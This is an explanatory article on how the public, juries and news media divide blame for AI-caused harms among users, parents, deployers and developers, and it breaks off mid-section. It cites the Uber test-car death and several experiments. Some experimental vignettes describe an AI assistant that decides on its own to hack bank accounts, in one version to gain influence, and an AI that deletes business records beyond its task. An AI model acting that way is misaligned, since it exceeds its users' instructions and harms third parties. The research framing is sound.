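# How public blame for AI harms is divided among users, families and developers

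## Why blame for an AI harm is hard to place

Blame for an AI harm is the judgement that a person or organisation did wrong in causing a death, injury or loss in which an AI system played a part. For example, a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, a medical program misses a tumour, or a chatbot responds badly to a person in crisis. In each case, many people acted beforehand, most of them never met the victim, and none of them chose in detail what the system did. Relatives, journalists, prosecutors and juries still blame only a few people or organisations. Philosophers studied this problem long before chatbots existed, first for governments and then for computers, and AI researchers have largely adopted their terms.

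### The parties to one harm

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) begins with two American teenagers who died by suicide in 2024 and 2025. One had formed an intense attachment to a Character.AI chatbot and the other to ChatGPT, and both had told the chatbots about their suicidal thoughts. Their families blamed the chatbots and sued the companies. Carro and Lagnado note that one could also look at parental oversight and at what public authorities did to protect minors. Choosing among such contributors, which psychologists call cause selection, comes before any question of proof.

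A fuller list for a death like this has at least eight parties. The right-hand column gives things each party could have done, whether or not it had a duty to do them.

| Party | What it might have done |
|---|---|
| User (the person who talks to the system, here also the victim) | Told another person about the conversations; given a true age |
| Family | Asked about the app; set parental controls; sought treatment |
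| School or clinician | Asked about chatbot use when assessing risk; warned the parents |
| Deployer (the company that offers the system to the public) | Checked ages; interrupted conversations about suicide; directed the user to human help |
| Developer (the company that builds the model) | Trained and tested the model for long conversations with people in distress; delayed release |
| Owner or investor | Paid for safety work; accepted slower growth |
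| App store | Raised the age rating; refused to list the app |
| Regulator | Set rules for testing or for minors; acted on earlier complaints |

The developer and deployer are often the same company, but a small firm may rent a large firm's model and build a companion app on it. The parties also differ greatly in what they can see. A deployer can keep a record of every conversation, while a parent may not know the app is on the phone. A user in crisis may be the party least able to do what the first row requires.

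### Kinds of responsibility

Under what lawyers call the "but-for" test, a party is causally responsible if the harm would not have happened without what it did or failed to do. All eight parties might meet that test for the same death, so causation alone does not distinguish well among them. Moral responsibility requires more. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (2014) states the usual criteria in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*: a person is responsible for an outcome insofar as their acts or omissions helped cause it and they did not act under compulsion or in ignorance.

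Legal responsibility has its own rules. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the accountable, who step forward to answer for a wrong, from the liable, who step forward to compensate the victim. The two groups overlap but are not identical. Under strict liability, a company pays for certain injuries even if nobody shows it was at fault. A company may also have acted badly and owe nothing, because the courts do not recognise the harm or the victim has no standing to sue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse responsibility with liability and so overlook the duty to answer for one's actions.

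Blame concerns past harm, but the duty to prevent the harm from happening again can fall on different people. A safety chief hired after a death is not to blame for it but has a good deal of responsibility for preventing another. Thompson bases a proposal called "prospective design responsibility" on this point. Investigators would study a past failure, separate individual mistakes from defects in the organisation, and give named people the job of monitoring those defects. If the failure recurred, everyone would know whose job it had been to prevent it. Thompson admits the irony of adding more people to solve a problem caused by having too many involved.

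### The problem of many hands

Thompson described the underlying difficulty in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute in so many ways to a modern state's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. The usual responses were to blame whoever was at the top of the hierarchy or the organisation as a whole. Thompson argued that both distort the idea of responsibility, and defended a personal standard based on what each official caused and willed.

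The later article gives more detailed reasons. A leader who publicly "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, and the gesture often stops people looking for anyone else at fault. Blaming only the organisation treats all its members as equally guilty or excuses them all, whatever each did. Thompson recommends describing the failure more narrowly. Perhaps no individual caused all the environmental damage of an oil spill, but particular people skipped the usual precautions in drilling the well. Ignorance also becomes a weaker excuse. An executive can be at fault without having foreseen that a particular crew would neglect a particular procedure, because a competent executive expects crews to neglect procedures sometimes and prepares for it.

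Thompson uses the commission on the attacks of September 2001 as an example of how not to assign responsibility. Its members decided against naming individuals, and in their report they described failures without identifying who was responsible, using phrases such as information "was not shared" and analysis "was not pooled". A reformer cannot tell from such phrases which office to redesign, so even people who care only about prevention, not punishment, need to know who did what.

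Thompson concedes that even after everyone has received a fair share of blame, the size of a disaster can exceed the sum of the shares. Braham and van Hees (2009) reply in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that philosophers have been too quick to find such shortfalls, an error they trace mainly to method. Both sides leave room for finding responsible individuals in most real cases, but they disagree about whether any of the harm is then left unaccounted for.

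### Four barriers in computing

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's problem to software and described it as one of four barriers to accountability. In a 2022 paper, Cooper, Nissenbaum and two colleagues restated the barriers for machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from data.

The first reason is that many people contribute to any one system, which is known as the problem of many hands. At a software company, one person seldom makes all the decisions. Separate teams write separate modules, programs depend on other programs, and the hardware can fail too. Machine learning involves still more people. Some choose the data and define the task, others train and compare versions of the model, and others monitor it after release. Many start from a general-purpose model that another company trained, which is also the work of many people. If that model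 then causes harm in a narrow use, the maker may be at fault for not stating its limits, or the buyer for not checking them. Widder and Nafus (2023), in *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*, interviewed 27 AI engineers and found that they often did not regard the questions in responsible-AI guidelines as theirs to deal with. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless call the tracing of such harms an addressable technical challenge. They attribute the difficulty largely to how companies organise the work.

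The second barrier is the "bug". Programmers describe errors as a natural hazard of any large system, which implies that nobody is responsible for them. This is more plausible now than in 1996, when it could look like a dodge, because a statistical model will get some cases wrong even when it works as intended. If a skin-cancer detector is 94 per cent accurate, its developers can call each missed tumour an expected error. If accuracy later falls, they can call the fall a bug, even though careless work may have caused it. But somebody decided that 94 per cent was good enough for patients, so the error rate is not a natural hazard.

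Third, people blame the computer. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet is a cause but intends nothing. The comparison is harder to keep in mind with a system that converses, and Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, review experiments in which people put some of the blame on the AI itself. Companies can take advantage of this. Ungless and colleagues cite the term "agency laundering" for distancing oneself from outcomes one is responsible for, and give Air Canada's attempt as an example. The attempt failed when a ruling held the airline as responsible for its chatbot's accuracy as for the content of its website.

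The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products while disclaiming responsibility in licences and terms of service. Cooper and colleagues add that companies cite trade secrets to keep out independent auditors, and that some reverse the third barrier by making a scapegoat of the human user. Their example is Tesla and accidents involving its Autopilot driving feature. The misuse defence is the argument that the harm came from using a product in a way its maker did not intend or permit. It can be valid, since people do misuse products, but it is an evasion when the maker left the intended use vague or advertised a different one.

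### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias went further than Nissenbaum. Traditionally, the manufacturer or operator of a machine is responsible for what it does. Matthias argued that this arrangement fails for machines that learn, because their makers and operators are in principle no longer able to predict what the machines will do, and can't fairly be held responsible for what they couldn't predict. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which no one is responsible under the traditional concepts.

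Thompson's treatment of ignorance suggests a reason to doubt that a model's unpredictable behaviour makes its developers blameless. A chatbot company can predict that some users will be in crisis and that its model will sometimes answer them badly, even though it cannot predict the model's exact words. If foreseeing the kind of failure is enough for fault, the responsibility gap narrows to harms of a kind that nobody had reason to expect. Strict liability could close the legal part of the gap by making the company pay even when it is not at fault, but the moral part would remain.

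In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish examined several well-known accidents with automated systems and the press coverage of them. She worried that the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, often after having had very little control over it, and that this protects the system and the organisation behind it. She compared this person to a car's crumple zone, which takes the force of a collision to protect the people inside.

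Writers often mention the two ideas together, but they imply different outcomes. If Matthias is right, some harms should end with no one to blame, and the victims bear the loss as bad luck. If Elish is right, blame should quickly fall on someone close to the machine and low in the organisation. Prosecution of an operator is therefore evidence against a gap in that case, but it is evidence for a crumple zone only if investigation shows that the operator had little real control. A chatbot usually has no operator apart from the user, so the nearest human may be the victim or a parent.

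### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. It was the first death involving an autonomous test vehicle. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, and Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed.

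The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it, and relied on the operator instead. Vasquez looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again about one second before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

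Before the crash, Uber had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. It had also cut the crew in each test car from two people to one, and it rarely checked recordings from the cameras that could show whether operators were watching the road. Arizona had no safety-focused process for approving such tests.

| Party | What the NTSB found | What followed in law |
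|---|---|---|
| Rafaela Vasquez | Probable cause: her phone distracted her, and she did not monitor the road or the system | Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide; she pleaded guilty to endangerment |
| Uber | Contributed: poor risk assessment, poor oversight of operators, too little done about their inattention | A prosecutor found no basis for criminal liability; Uber settled with the family |
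| Elaine Herzberg | Contributed: she crossed outside a crosswalk, impaired by drugs | None |
| Arizona Department of Transportation | Contributed: insufficient oversight of testing | No prosecution |

Uber's part in the criminal case ended early. The local prosecutors, in Maricopa County, had worked with Uber before, so they handed the decision to neighbouring Yavapai County because of the conflict of interest. In March 2019 the Yavapai county attorney replied in a short letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company (Polk, 2019). The letter gives no reasons, and Polk sent it eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings on Uber's safety culture. Polk returned the rest of the case with advice to have an expert establish what the operator would or should have seen. By then, Uber had settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme (Fortune,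 2019). Because of the settlement, no civil jury weighed the company's share of fault against the operator's.

Vasquez was charged in September 2020 and entered her plea in July 2023, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. A judge gave her three years of supervised probation, and the felony could become a misdemeanour if she completed it. Newsday (2023) reported that the prosecutor told the judge Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road, and that her lawyer answered that Uber had put her in the car without a second employee and that a crash was inevitable. The authorities said she was watching a television show, but her lawyers said the show was playing on her personal phone while she looked at work messages on another.

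It is hard to find a responsibility gap in the Uber case. Uber knew that its system was unfinished and would sometimes fail, so it put a person in the driver's seat, and the NTSB faulted the company for mishandling a risk it had anticipated. Investigators were also able to list the parties who contributed to the crash, even though there were many.

Elish's idea fits better, since the only person to face criminal punishment was the one nearest the machine. But Vasquez did have some control. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen it, and one board member wrote that Vasquez knew of the rule against using a phone. The NTSB also found that long distraction is a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people pay less attention when they watch over a machine that nearly always works. Vasquez had made the same trip 73 times without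 a crash. She was at fault, but her employer should have expected this kind of lapse and had not guarded against it, so the main mistake was to blame only her.

The wording of the official finding may have helped keep blame from spreading beyond Vasquez. The NTSB does not assign fault or blame, and federal law keeps its accident reports out of damages suits. But it had to name a probable cause, and it named Vasquez's inattention and listed everything else as contributing. Visual Expert, a site on human perception in accidents, objected to that division. In its story on the plea, Newsday wrote "main cause" instead of "probable cause".

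Responsibility for preventing another crash fell to institutions. The NTSB addressed six recommendations to the federal road-safety agency, the state of Arizona, the association of state motor vehicle administrators and Uber, and none to test-car operators. Uber put a second operator back in each car, began to monitor operators' attention in real time and left the Volvo's emergency braking switched on. The median beside the crash site had a decorative brick path that looked like a place to walk, and the city of Tempe replaced it with rocks.

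## How people divide blame in experiments and surveys

The NTSB took twenty months to reach its findings on the Tempe crash, but most people who form an opinion about an AI harm do so in a few minutes, from a short secondhand account. Psychologists can reproduce that situation fairly closely by giving a few hundred people the same short account, changing a detail for some of them, and comparing how each group assigns blame.

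### The Path Model of Blame

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, treat blame as a judgement that needs grounds, which separates it from mere anger. Their Path Model describes how people arrive at those grounds. Someone notices that an event has broken a norm, and then works through up to five questions about each party:

1. Causation: did this party help bring the event about? If not, there is nothing to blame it for.
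2. Intent: did it do so on purpose?
3. Reasons, if it acted on purpose: a good justification leaves little blame, and the lack of one leaves the most.
4. Obligation, if it did not act on purpose: should it have prevented the event?
5. Capacity, again only if it did not act on purpose: could it have prevented the event?

Nobody answers all five questions about the same party, because people ask one of two sets of questions depending on whether they think the party acted intentionally. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) called this a "step model" in an earlier chapter because each judgement builds on the one before.

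Suppose a chatbot gives a fifteen-year-old a dangerous diet, she follows it in secret, and she is hospitalized. She helped cause the harm but did not intend it. People expect others to take some care of their own health, but they expect less of a child, and she may have had no way to tell the diet was dangerous. Her father contributed only by failing to step in. He clearly had an obligation to protect her, so his blame depends almost entirely on his capacity to act, meaning whether he knew about the app and whether a reasonable effort would have turned up the conversations.

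The developer did not want anyone in hospital either. It had an obligation to prevent the harm if its role or an earlier warning gave it one, and it had the capacity if it could have tested for this kind of advice and blocked it. But an observer can also put the developer on the other track if staff had reported the problem and managers released the model anyway. The release was then deliberate, so the observer will want to know the reason, and beating a competitor to market is a poor one. A family and a company can therefore agree on nearly every fact and still disagree about blame, because they put the company on different tracks.

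Other psychologists doubted that people work through the questions so neatly. Spellman argued in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals* that the process may run in both directions and repeat, as people imagine how things might have gone otherwise. Someone who already thinks a company is reckless may look harder for what it could have done differently. Niemi and Young (2014) suggested in *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape* that victim blaming may be an exception to standard models. Both doubts matter for AI harms, where the user is sometimes also the victim.

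### Five studies of one bank hack

Carro and Lagnado ran five online experiments with British and American adults, 50 in the first and about 160 in each of the others. All five used versions of one story, in which an AI system or a person hacks hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank. Participants rated every party from 0 to 100 on causation, blame and how far it could have foreseen the outcome. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without that party. The scales were separate, so blaming one party more did not oblige anyone to blame another less. These are the mean ratings for blame:

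| Study | Story | Human | AI system | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User sets a vague goal; AI chooses to hack | 45 | 78 | – |
| 2 | User orders the hack; AI carries it out | 87 | 47 | – |
| 2 | User sets a vague goal; AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 | – |
| 2 | AI sets its own goal and chooses to hack | 49 | 73 | – |
| 3 | AI orders the hack; human carries it out | 87 | 57 | – |
| 3 | AI sets a vague goal; human chooses to hack | 94 | 26 | – |
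| 4 | User orders the hack; developer knew of the risk | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| 4 | User sets a vague goal; developer tested too little | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| 5 | User orders the hack; AI described as two parts | 93 | 48 and 50 | – |
| 5 | User sets a vague goal; AI described as two parts | 28 | 70 and 79 | – |

In Study 1, an ordinary user called Henry Brown asks an AI assistant to "generate money quickly", and the assistant decides by itself that hacking is the best way. Participants blamed the AI much more than Brown. They also rated it as better able to foresee the losses (68 against 38) and as more of a cause (80 against 42). Of their written explanations, 26 per cent mentioned intent or foresight, 20 per cent mentioned autonomy and 18 per cent mentioned a broken norm.

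Study 2 varied how much the AI decided. When Brown explicitly told it to break into the accounts, he got most of the blame, even though the AI did the hacking. When he gave only the vague instruction, his blame fell by 37 points and the AI's rose by more than a quarter of the scale. The ratings hardly moved in the last version, which gave the AI still more autonomy. In that version, Brown merely mentioned that he needed funds for a political campaign, and the AI decided to get money to increase its own influence. People seem to have cared about who chose the crime, not how independent the AI was in general.

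When Brown had not asked for anything illegal, people blamed him less than the machine. Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone would instead lead us to expect Brown, as the nearest human, to absorb the blame.

Study 3 swapped the roles of the AI and the human. A person who chose to hack after a vague suggestion from an AI received a blame score of 94, while an AI that made the same choice had received 74. A person who hacked on an AI's orders scored 87, the same as the person who gave such orders in Study 2. Participants blamed the AI heavily, but they blamed a human more for the same act. Carro and Lagnado attribute this to people seeing a human as free to refuse an instruction and an AI as much less free to do so.

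Study 4 added the developer. In one version, the developer's tests had shown before release that the AI could identify banking infrastructure and suggest attacks, but the developer released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. In the other, the developer had not tested enough to find out. Participants blamed it about equally in both versions (78 and 82), so not knowing what the AI could do did not reduce the developer's blame. When Brown ordered the hack, participants thought the developer had been better able than Brown to foresee the outcome (81 versus 71).

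When the story included the developer, Brown's blame for the vague request fell from 50 to 36. The AI's fell from 74 to 68, which could be chance. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human to the story affects how people judge the other humans but not how they judge the machine. The evidence that it doesn't affect how they judge the machine is thin. They compared the new participants with those from Study 2, and the fall in Brown's blame was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044). A direct test did not show that his rating had dropped by more than the AI's. The story had also changed in other ways, since Brown now went grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised, which if anything should have raised his blame. When he had ordered the hack, the developer's presence did not reduce his blame.

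Study 5 gives another reason for doubt. It described the AI as a language model that planned the hack and a separate tool that carried it out, without adding another person to the story. Brown's blame for the vague request fell to 28, further than it had fallen when the developer was introduced. So people may blame a user who meant no harm less whenever a story contains more causes, whether people or software. An account of a chatbot death that describes the software in detail could also lead readers to blame the user less, though nobody in these studies read such an account.

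### Taking the AI out of the verdict

A jury cannot use separate scales. It has to divide fault into shares that add up to 100 per cent, and it cannot give any of them to the AI, which is not a legal person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, investigated where the AI's share goes. They recruited 199 Americans with at least a bachelor's degree to act as mock jurors, and each judged two of four stories. In every story a victim loses $100,000 and sues both the user of an AI system and its deployer:

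- A fan makes fake recordings of an influencer pleading for help, one of them with AI, and a scammer uses a recording to extract a ransom from her husband.
- A man with a kidney condition ignores a warning on an AI-written diet plan, also follows a friend's advice to fast, and needs hospital treatment.
- An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to a chatbot. The deployer trains its system on the text, other users retrieve long excerpts, and the author loses his book deal.
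- A restaurant owner asks an AI to fix a slow website, and it deletes business records that a neighbour kept on the same server.

The jurors first learned that a party is legally at fault if it was careless, the harm probably would not have happened without that carelessness, and harm of that kind was foreseeable. They then divided fault three times. In Phase 1, they divided it among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. In Phase 2, they learned that the AI could not bear fault and divided it among the other three. In Phase 3, they learned a legal rule for converting fault into money and divided the fault again while an on-screen calculator showed who would pay what.

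Of the 190 jurors who passed a comprehension check on both stories, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI some fault in at least one story. Jurors faulted the AI in 40 per cent of answers about the leaked novel and 37 per cent of those about the deleted records. They did so far less often for the kidnapping scam (16 per cent) and the diet (10 per cent), two stories in which the AI had not contributed to the harm. Jurors who attributed more of a mind to the AI systems they use were at most slightly more inclined to blame the AI.

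The jurors meant different things by blaming the AI. One put 65 per cent of the blame on the AI for deleting the records and none on the company, which "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Jurors who reason this way in effect clear the company of blame before anyone mentions the law. Another juror gave the AI 35 per cent but added that it could delete files only because its deployer allowed it to.

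Nguyen and colleagues call it blame leakage when the AI's share ends up with the victim or the user instead of the deployer. They measure it in two ways. Write V, D and U for the shares of the victim, deployer and user, with 1 and 2 for the phase, and A for the AI's share in Phase 1. The absolute measure takes as its baseline that the deployer should absorb the whole of A:

Absolute leakage = (V₂ − V₁) + (U₂ − U₁) = A − (D₂ − D₁)

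The proportional measure allows for jurors who simply scale up the three remaining shares until they again make 100. Each party's expected share, marked with an asterisk, is its Phase 1 share multiplied by 100 / (100 − A):

Proportional leakage = (V₂ − V\*) + (U₂ − U\*) = D\* − D₂

Three jurors happened to give identical answers about the leaked novel in Phase 1: 10 per cent to the author, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the editor who used the chatbot, and 15 to the AI. Scaling up would turn the first three shares into 11.8, 47.1 and 41.2. The jurors went three different ways:

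| Juror | Victim | Deployer | User | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | 10 | 55 | 35 | 0 | −8 |
| P099 | 12 | 47 | 41 | 8 | 0 |
| P033 | 25 | 30 | 45 | 25 | 17 |

P167 gave the AI's whole share of the blame to the deployer. P099 raised everyone else's share in proportion, which looks like leakage on the absolute measure but not on the proportional one. P033 removed the AI's share and also cut the deployer's by ten points, which left the victim and the user with much larger shares. If each party is liable only for its own share of the $100,000, the victim can recover $90,000 under P167's verdict and $75,000 under P033's. The deployer would owe $55,000 under the first and $30,000 under the second.

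Of the 97 answers that had given the AI some fault, 71 (73 per cent) leaked fault on the absolute measure: 31 to the user only, 23 to the victim only and 17 to both. The proportional measure cannot be calculated for the two answers that had put all the fault on the AI. Of the remaining 95, 26 (27 per cent) leaked fault on that measure.

The 73 per cent figure matters if a company should answer for its AI as an employer answers for an employee, a position that Nguyen and colleagues describe without fully endorsing. The lower figure is better evidence of a tendency to turn on the victim or the user, because P099 only scaled up the remaining shares, as American courts usually do when one party cannot pay its share. The 26 answers are about 7 per cent of all the usable answers in the experiment. Some of those changes may also have been second thoughts. The experiment cannot rule this out, because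 no group of jurors repeated the task with the AI still on the list.

The experiment also tested the Path Model. Nguyen and colleagues ranked the parties by the jurors' own answers about causation, intent, obligation and capacity. In Phase 2, jurors gave the higher-ranked party at least as much fault in 84 per cent of the pairs compared, against 58 per cent if the shares had been shuffled at random. But when two parties had exactly the same answers, their shares came within ten points of each other only 37 per cent of the time, against 27 per cent by chance. The model is good at predicting who gets more blame but poor at predicting how much, so other factors may have a large influence on the shares.

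### When the jurors saw the money

The money itself could be one such influence. Some American rules for dividing damages have a threshold at which one more point of fault can leave a victim with nothing or make a defendant pay everyone's share. In Phase 3, two-thirds of the jurors learned one of four such rules, and the rest learned rules without a threshold. Nguyen and colleagues expected jurors to adjust their findings to put the victim on the favorable side of the threshold.

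Only 10 of 258 answers crossed the threshold after the juror learned of it, nine of them in the victim's favour. Among jurors who did not know about the threshold, 3 of 131 answers crossed it. Across the four rules together, learning about a threshold made a finding on the victim's side 3.9 percentage points more likely, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 7.6. No single rule had a clear effect, but the intervals are fairly wide. For the rule that makes a defendant with at least 51 per cent of the fault liable for the whole recoverable sum, an effect of almost 15 points remains possible.

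One juror who crossed a line had put 50 per cent on the owner of the deleted records, enough under the new rule to leave him with nothing. The juror changed it to 49, called this "a small adjustment", and repeated the earlier reasons. Another raised the deployer's share for the leaked novel from 10 per cent to exactly 51, assuming that the company had led the editor to believe the manuscript would be safe, though nothing in the story supported this. Nguyen and colleagues found that the jurors who crossed a line and explained themselves never acknowledged the rule or its effect on the money, and brought up new facts or arguments instead. This would fit Spellman's two-way process if the wish for an outcome came first.

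Because there were few crossings, Nguyen and colleagues infer that legislators could let victims collect full damages from a careless deployer without tempting juries to invent fault. That would help when jurors shift blame to a user with no money, but not in the 23 answers that shifted blame only to the victim. The jurors were also not told which party could pay, and each decided alone, without deliberating.

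### Patients, parents and children

None of these stories involves a child or a death, and fewer experiments resemble the cases now in court. In *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents* (2025), Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado gave 298 people a story in which a clinician refers a patient to a therapist, and the patient harms herself a few hours after talking to the therapist. The therapist was either an AI or a human on a helpline, and was warm, scripted or uncaring. Participants rated the therapist, the clinician, and the founder who had designed the AI or trained the human.

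Participants blamed the AI therapist about as much as the human one. They blamed an uncaring human therapist far more than the founder or the clinician, but did not blame an uncaring AI significantly more than either. In the scripted and uncaring versions, they also thought the AI's founder was better able than the AI to foresee the outcome. People therefore seem to associate developers more closely with their products than trainers with their staff. This offers some reassurance to anyone who fears that a conversational AI will simply shield its developer from blame.

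Because the subject was sensitive, Qiao and colleagues did not ask participants to rate the patient. Some mentioned her responsibility anyway when they explained their answers. It came up in 24 per cent of explanations when the therapist had been warm and nobody else had obviously failed, compared with 10 per cent when the therapist had followed a script and 4 per cent when it had been uncaring.

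Parents do share the blame in a study of Moxie, a small companion robot for children that stopped working when its maker, Embodied, ran out of money and shut down the service. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I don't Want You to Die*, showed 72 American adults a four-minute video of distressed children saying goodbye to their robots, then asked open questions about who was responsible for the children's suffering. Participants most often named the company, for its finances and for designing a robot that depended on its servers, but they also named parents, developers, marketers and government. Many said the company should warn about attachment and parents should limit it.

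Answers differed by politics and by whether participants had children. Democrats tended to describe a corporate failure and propose laws or public support, while Republicans talked more about parents who had let their children become dependent. Parents focused on how to guide a child through the loss, while people without children were more likely to condemn the decision to buy the robot. With only 72 participants and no count of how many in each group held each view, these differences could be tested in a larger survey but are not estimates of public opinion. The harm was also unusual because it came from the service ending rather than from anything the robot said.

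Parents have sometimes held themselves responsible. In January 2018 the advocacy group Common Sense Media commissioned a poll of more than 1,000 American parents whose children watched YouTube. According to Kidscreen's *Only 10% of US parents say YouTube must deal with inappropriate videos* (2018), 81 per cent said they alone were responsible for keeping their children from inappropriate videos, and 10 per cent said YouTube was. Yet 62 per cent said their children had already seen such videos on the site.

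The poll is nearly nine years old, and people would probably answer differently about chatbots. YouTube mostly shows videos that other people made, whereas a chatbot company's own product writes the replies. A parent can also check a video at a glance but has to read a private conversation to know what it contains. The question also matters, because the parents in the poll were thinking about prevention, before any particular harm, while the people in the Moxie study had just watched children cry.

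### Conflicting results and the missing parent

Researchers disagree on whether people blame a machine more or less than a human for the same act. Carro and Lagnado found that people blamed the machine less, and Qiao and colleagues found no difference. Results for self-driving cars are also mixed. Nguyen and colleagues cite one experiment in which people blamed automated drivers more than human ones, and another in which people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both members had made a mistake. Researchers also differ in how they summarise a 2021 experiment by Stuart and Kneer, which compared a robot, a human and a corporation that made the same decision. Nguyen and colleagues report that people blamed all three to a relatively similar degree, while Carro and Lagnado report that people blamed the robot less.

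Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers count as blame. Ungless and colleagues cite a self-driving car study that measured blame partly by asking whether the engineer deserved punishment, whether the company deserved a financial penalty, and whether the car deserved to be "destroyed". These may not be the same thing. They also describe experiments by Lima and colleagues in which participants wanted to punish AI systems but doubted that punishment would work as retribution or as a deterrent, and mostly refused to grant an AI the assets or independence that would make punishment meaningful. People who give an AI a high blame score may therefore be expressing anger at what happened more than a belief that the machine is an offender.

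The results for companies differ even more, because the researchers wrote different conduct into the stories. Carro and Lagnado's developer had ignored a danger or failed to look for it, and participants gave it about 80 out of 100. In the kidnapping scam and the diet plan, the deployer had not contributed to the harm. Among the mock jurors who judged both stories, 88 per cent of the answers in Phase 2 gave the deployer no fault. People blamed the company when they read that it had done something wrong. In a real case, whether the company did something wrong is usually in dispute.

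Researchers also choose which parties people can blame. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), a survey on humanlike wording about AI, participants rank the user, the "developer or deployer", and the AI for each harm. One of the harms is a severe allergic reaction after a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer wrong information. Participants could reasonably see the restaurant as either the user or the deployer. If they see it as the deployer, they can't rank it separately from the company that built the model.

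The bank hack, the four mock-jury stories and the therapy story do not include a parent, so these experiments cannot show whether attention to a parent takes blame away from the company, the child or neither. Studies 4 and 5 of the bank hack suggest that an extra cause can lower the blame of a user who meant no harm, but Brown is an adult and the loss is money. A bereaved parent is also harder to categorize than a careless developer, because the parent may have contributed to the harm, has suffered the loss and is often the person who sues. To test the effect of a parent on blame, researchers would have to give several groups the same story about a child and a chatbot, varying whether a parent appears and how much that parent knew.

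## How news coverage assigns blame

After a real death, reporters and editors decide which parties appear in the story, as researchers did in the bank-hack and mock-jury experiments. Most readers never see another account. Journalists choose whether to mention a parent or an earlier warning, and whether to present the death as one family's loss or as part of a wider problem.

### Episodic and thematic frames

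An episodic frame presents an issue through one person or event, such as a steelworker who has lost his job. A thematic frame presents it as a general condition with causes and trends, such as the decline of the steel industry. In *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), the political scientist Shanto Iyengar tested whether the frame affects whom viewers hold responsible. Volunteers watched a tape of television news stories in which one story had an episodic version for some viewers and a thematic version for others. They then said in their own words what caused the problem and what would solve it, and Iyengar compared how often they mentioned individuals and society.

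Springer and Harwood, who later studied the same question, summarise the results for crime, poverty and unemployment. After thematic reports, viewers blamed failed government programmes, the political climate or the economy. After episodic reports about particular poor people, they were more likely to hold the poor responsible for poverty. For unemployment, however, viewers mostly blamed the economy or the government whichever version they saw. In *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues*, Iyengar (1996) argued that television's reliance on episodic stories leads viewers to blame private actors for national problems and to overlook what political leaders did or failed to do.

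Later results are less clear. According to Springer and Harwood, earlier research only somewhat supports the prediction that thematic messages make people less willing to cut welfare programmes. Simmons (2019) tested the idea on a police shooting. The episodic version stressed the officer's excellent record, and the thematic version stressed racial differences between the police department and the community. Simmons expected the episodic version to reduce blame for the officer, but the framing results were inconclusive, and people's own race and ideology made a significant difference. Because the two versions contained different facts, even a clear result would have been hard to attribute to the frame. The design does raise the possibility that an episodic story's effect depends on whether it follows the person who was harmed or the person who might be at fault, a distinction that Iyengar's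 poverty stories could hide.

News reports of chatbot deaths often direct blame at a company, although on Iyengar's account a report about one dead teenager should lead readers to blame the teenager or the family. In June 2026, for example, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over her daughter's death. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) has a headline about one young woman on one night, and it ends with the mother suing OpenAI. The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) also starts with one family, though its first sentence describes the case as the latest of several.

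Iyengar's contrast between private and governmental actors resolves part of the puzzle, because a company is a private actor. A reader who blames OpenAI is still blaming someone in the story rather than a broader problem such as the shortage of psychiatric care. The stories also differ in whom they include. A report on a poor family seldom shows anyone who made them poor, so readers see no one else to blame. A report on a chatbot death includes the chatbot's replies and usually a relative who accuses its maker. This explanation is a conjecture, since Iyengar studied issues such as poverty, crime and terrorism, not lawsuits against companies.

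### Counting what reporters write

Few researchers have counted whom journalists blame for AI harms. The most detailed count for chatbots comes from Hudon and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*. They searched Google News for terms such as "AI chatbot" together with "suicide" or "psychosis", screened the first 100 results of each search, and kept 71 articles in English or French about 36 cases. The articles appeared between September 2025 and January 2026, and two-thirds came from American outlets. Two coders read each one and recorded the tone of the headline, the person's history, the evidence, the wording of any causal claim and the main cause the article put forward. They recorded a main cause for 61 articles:

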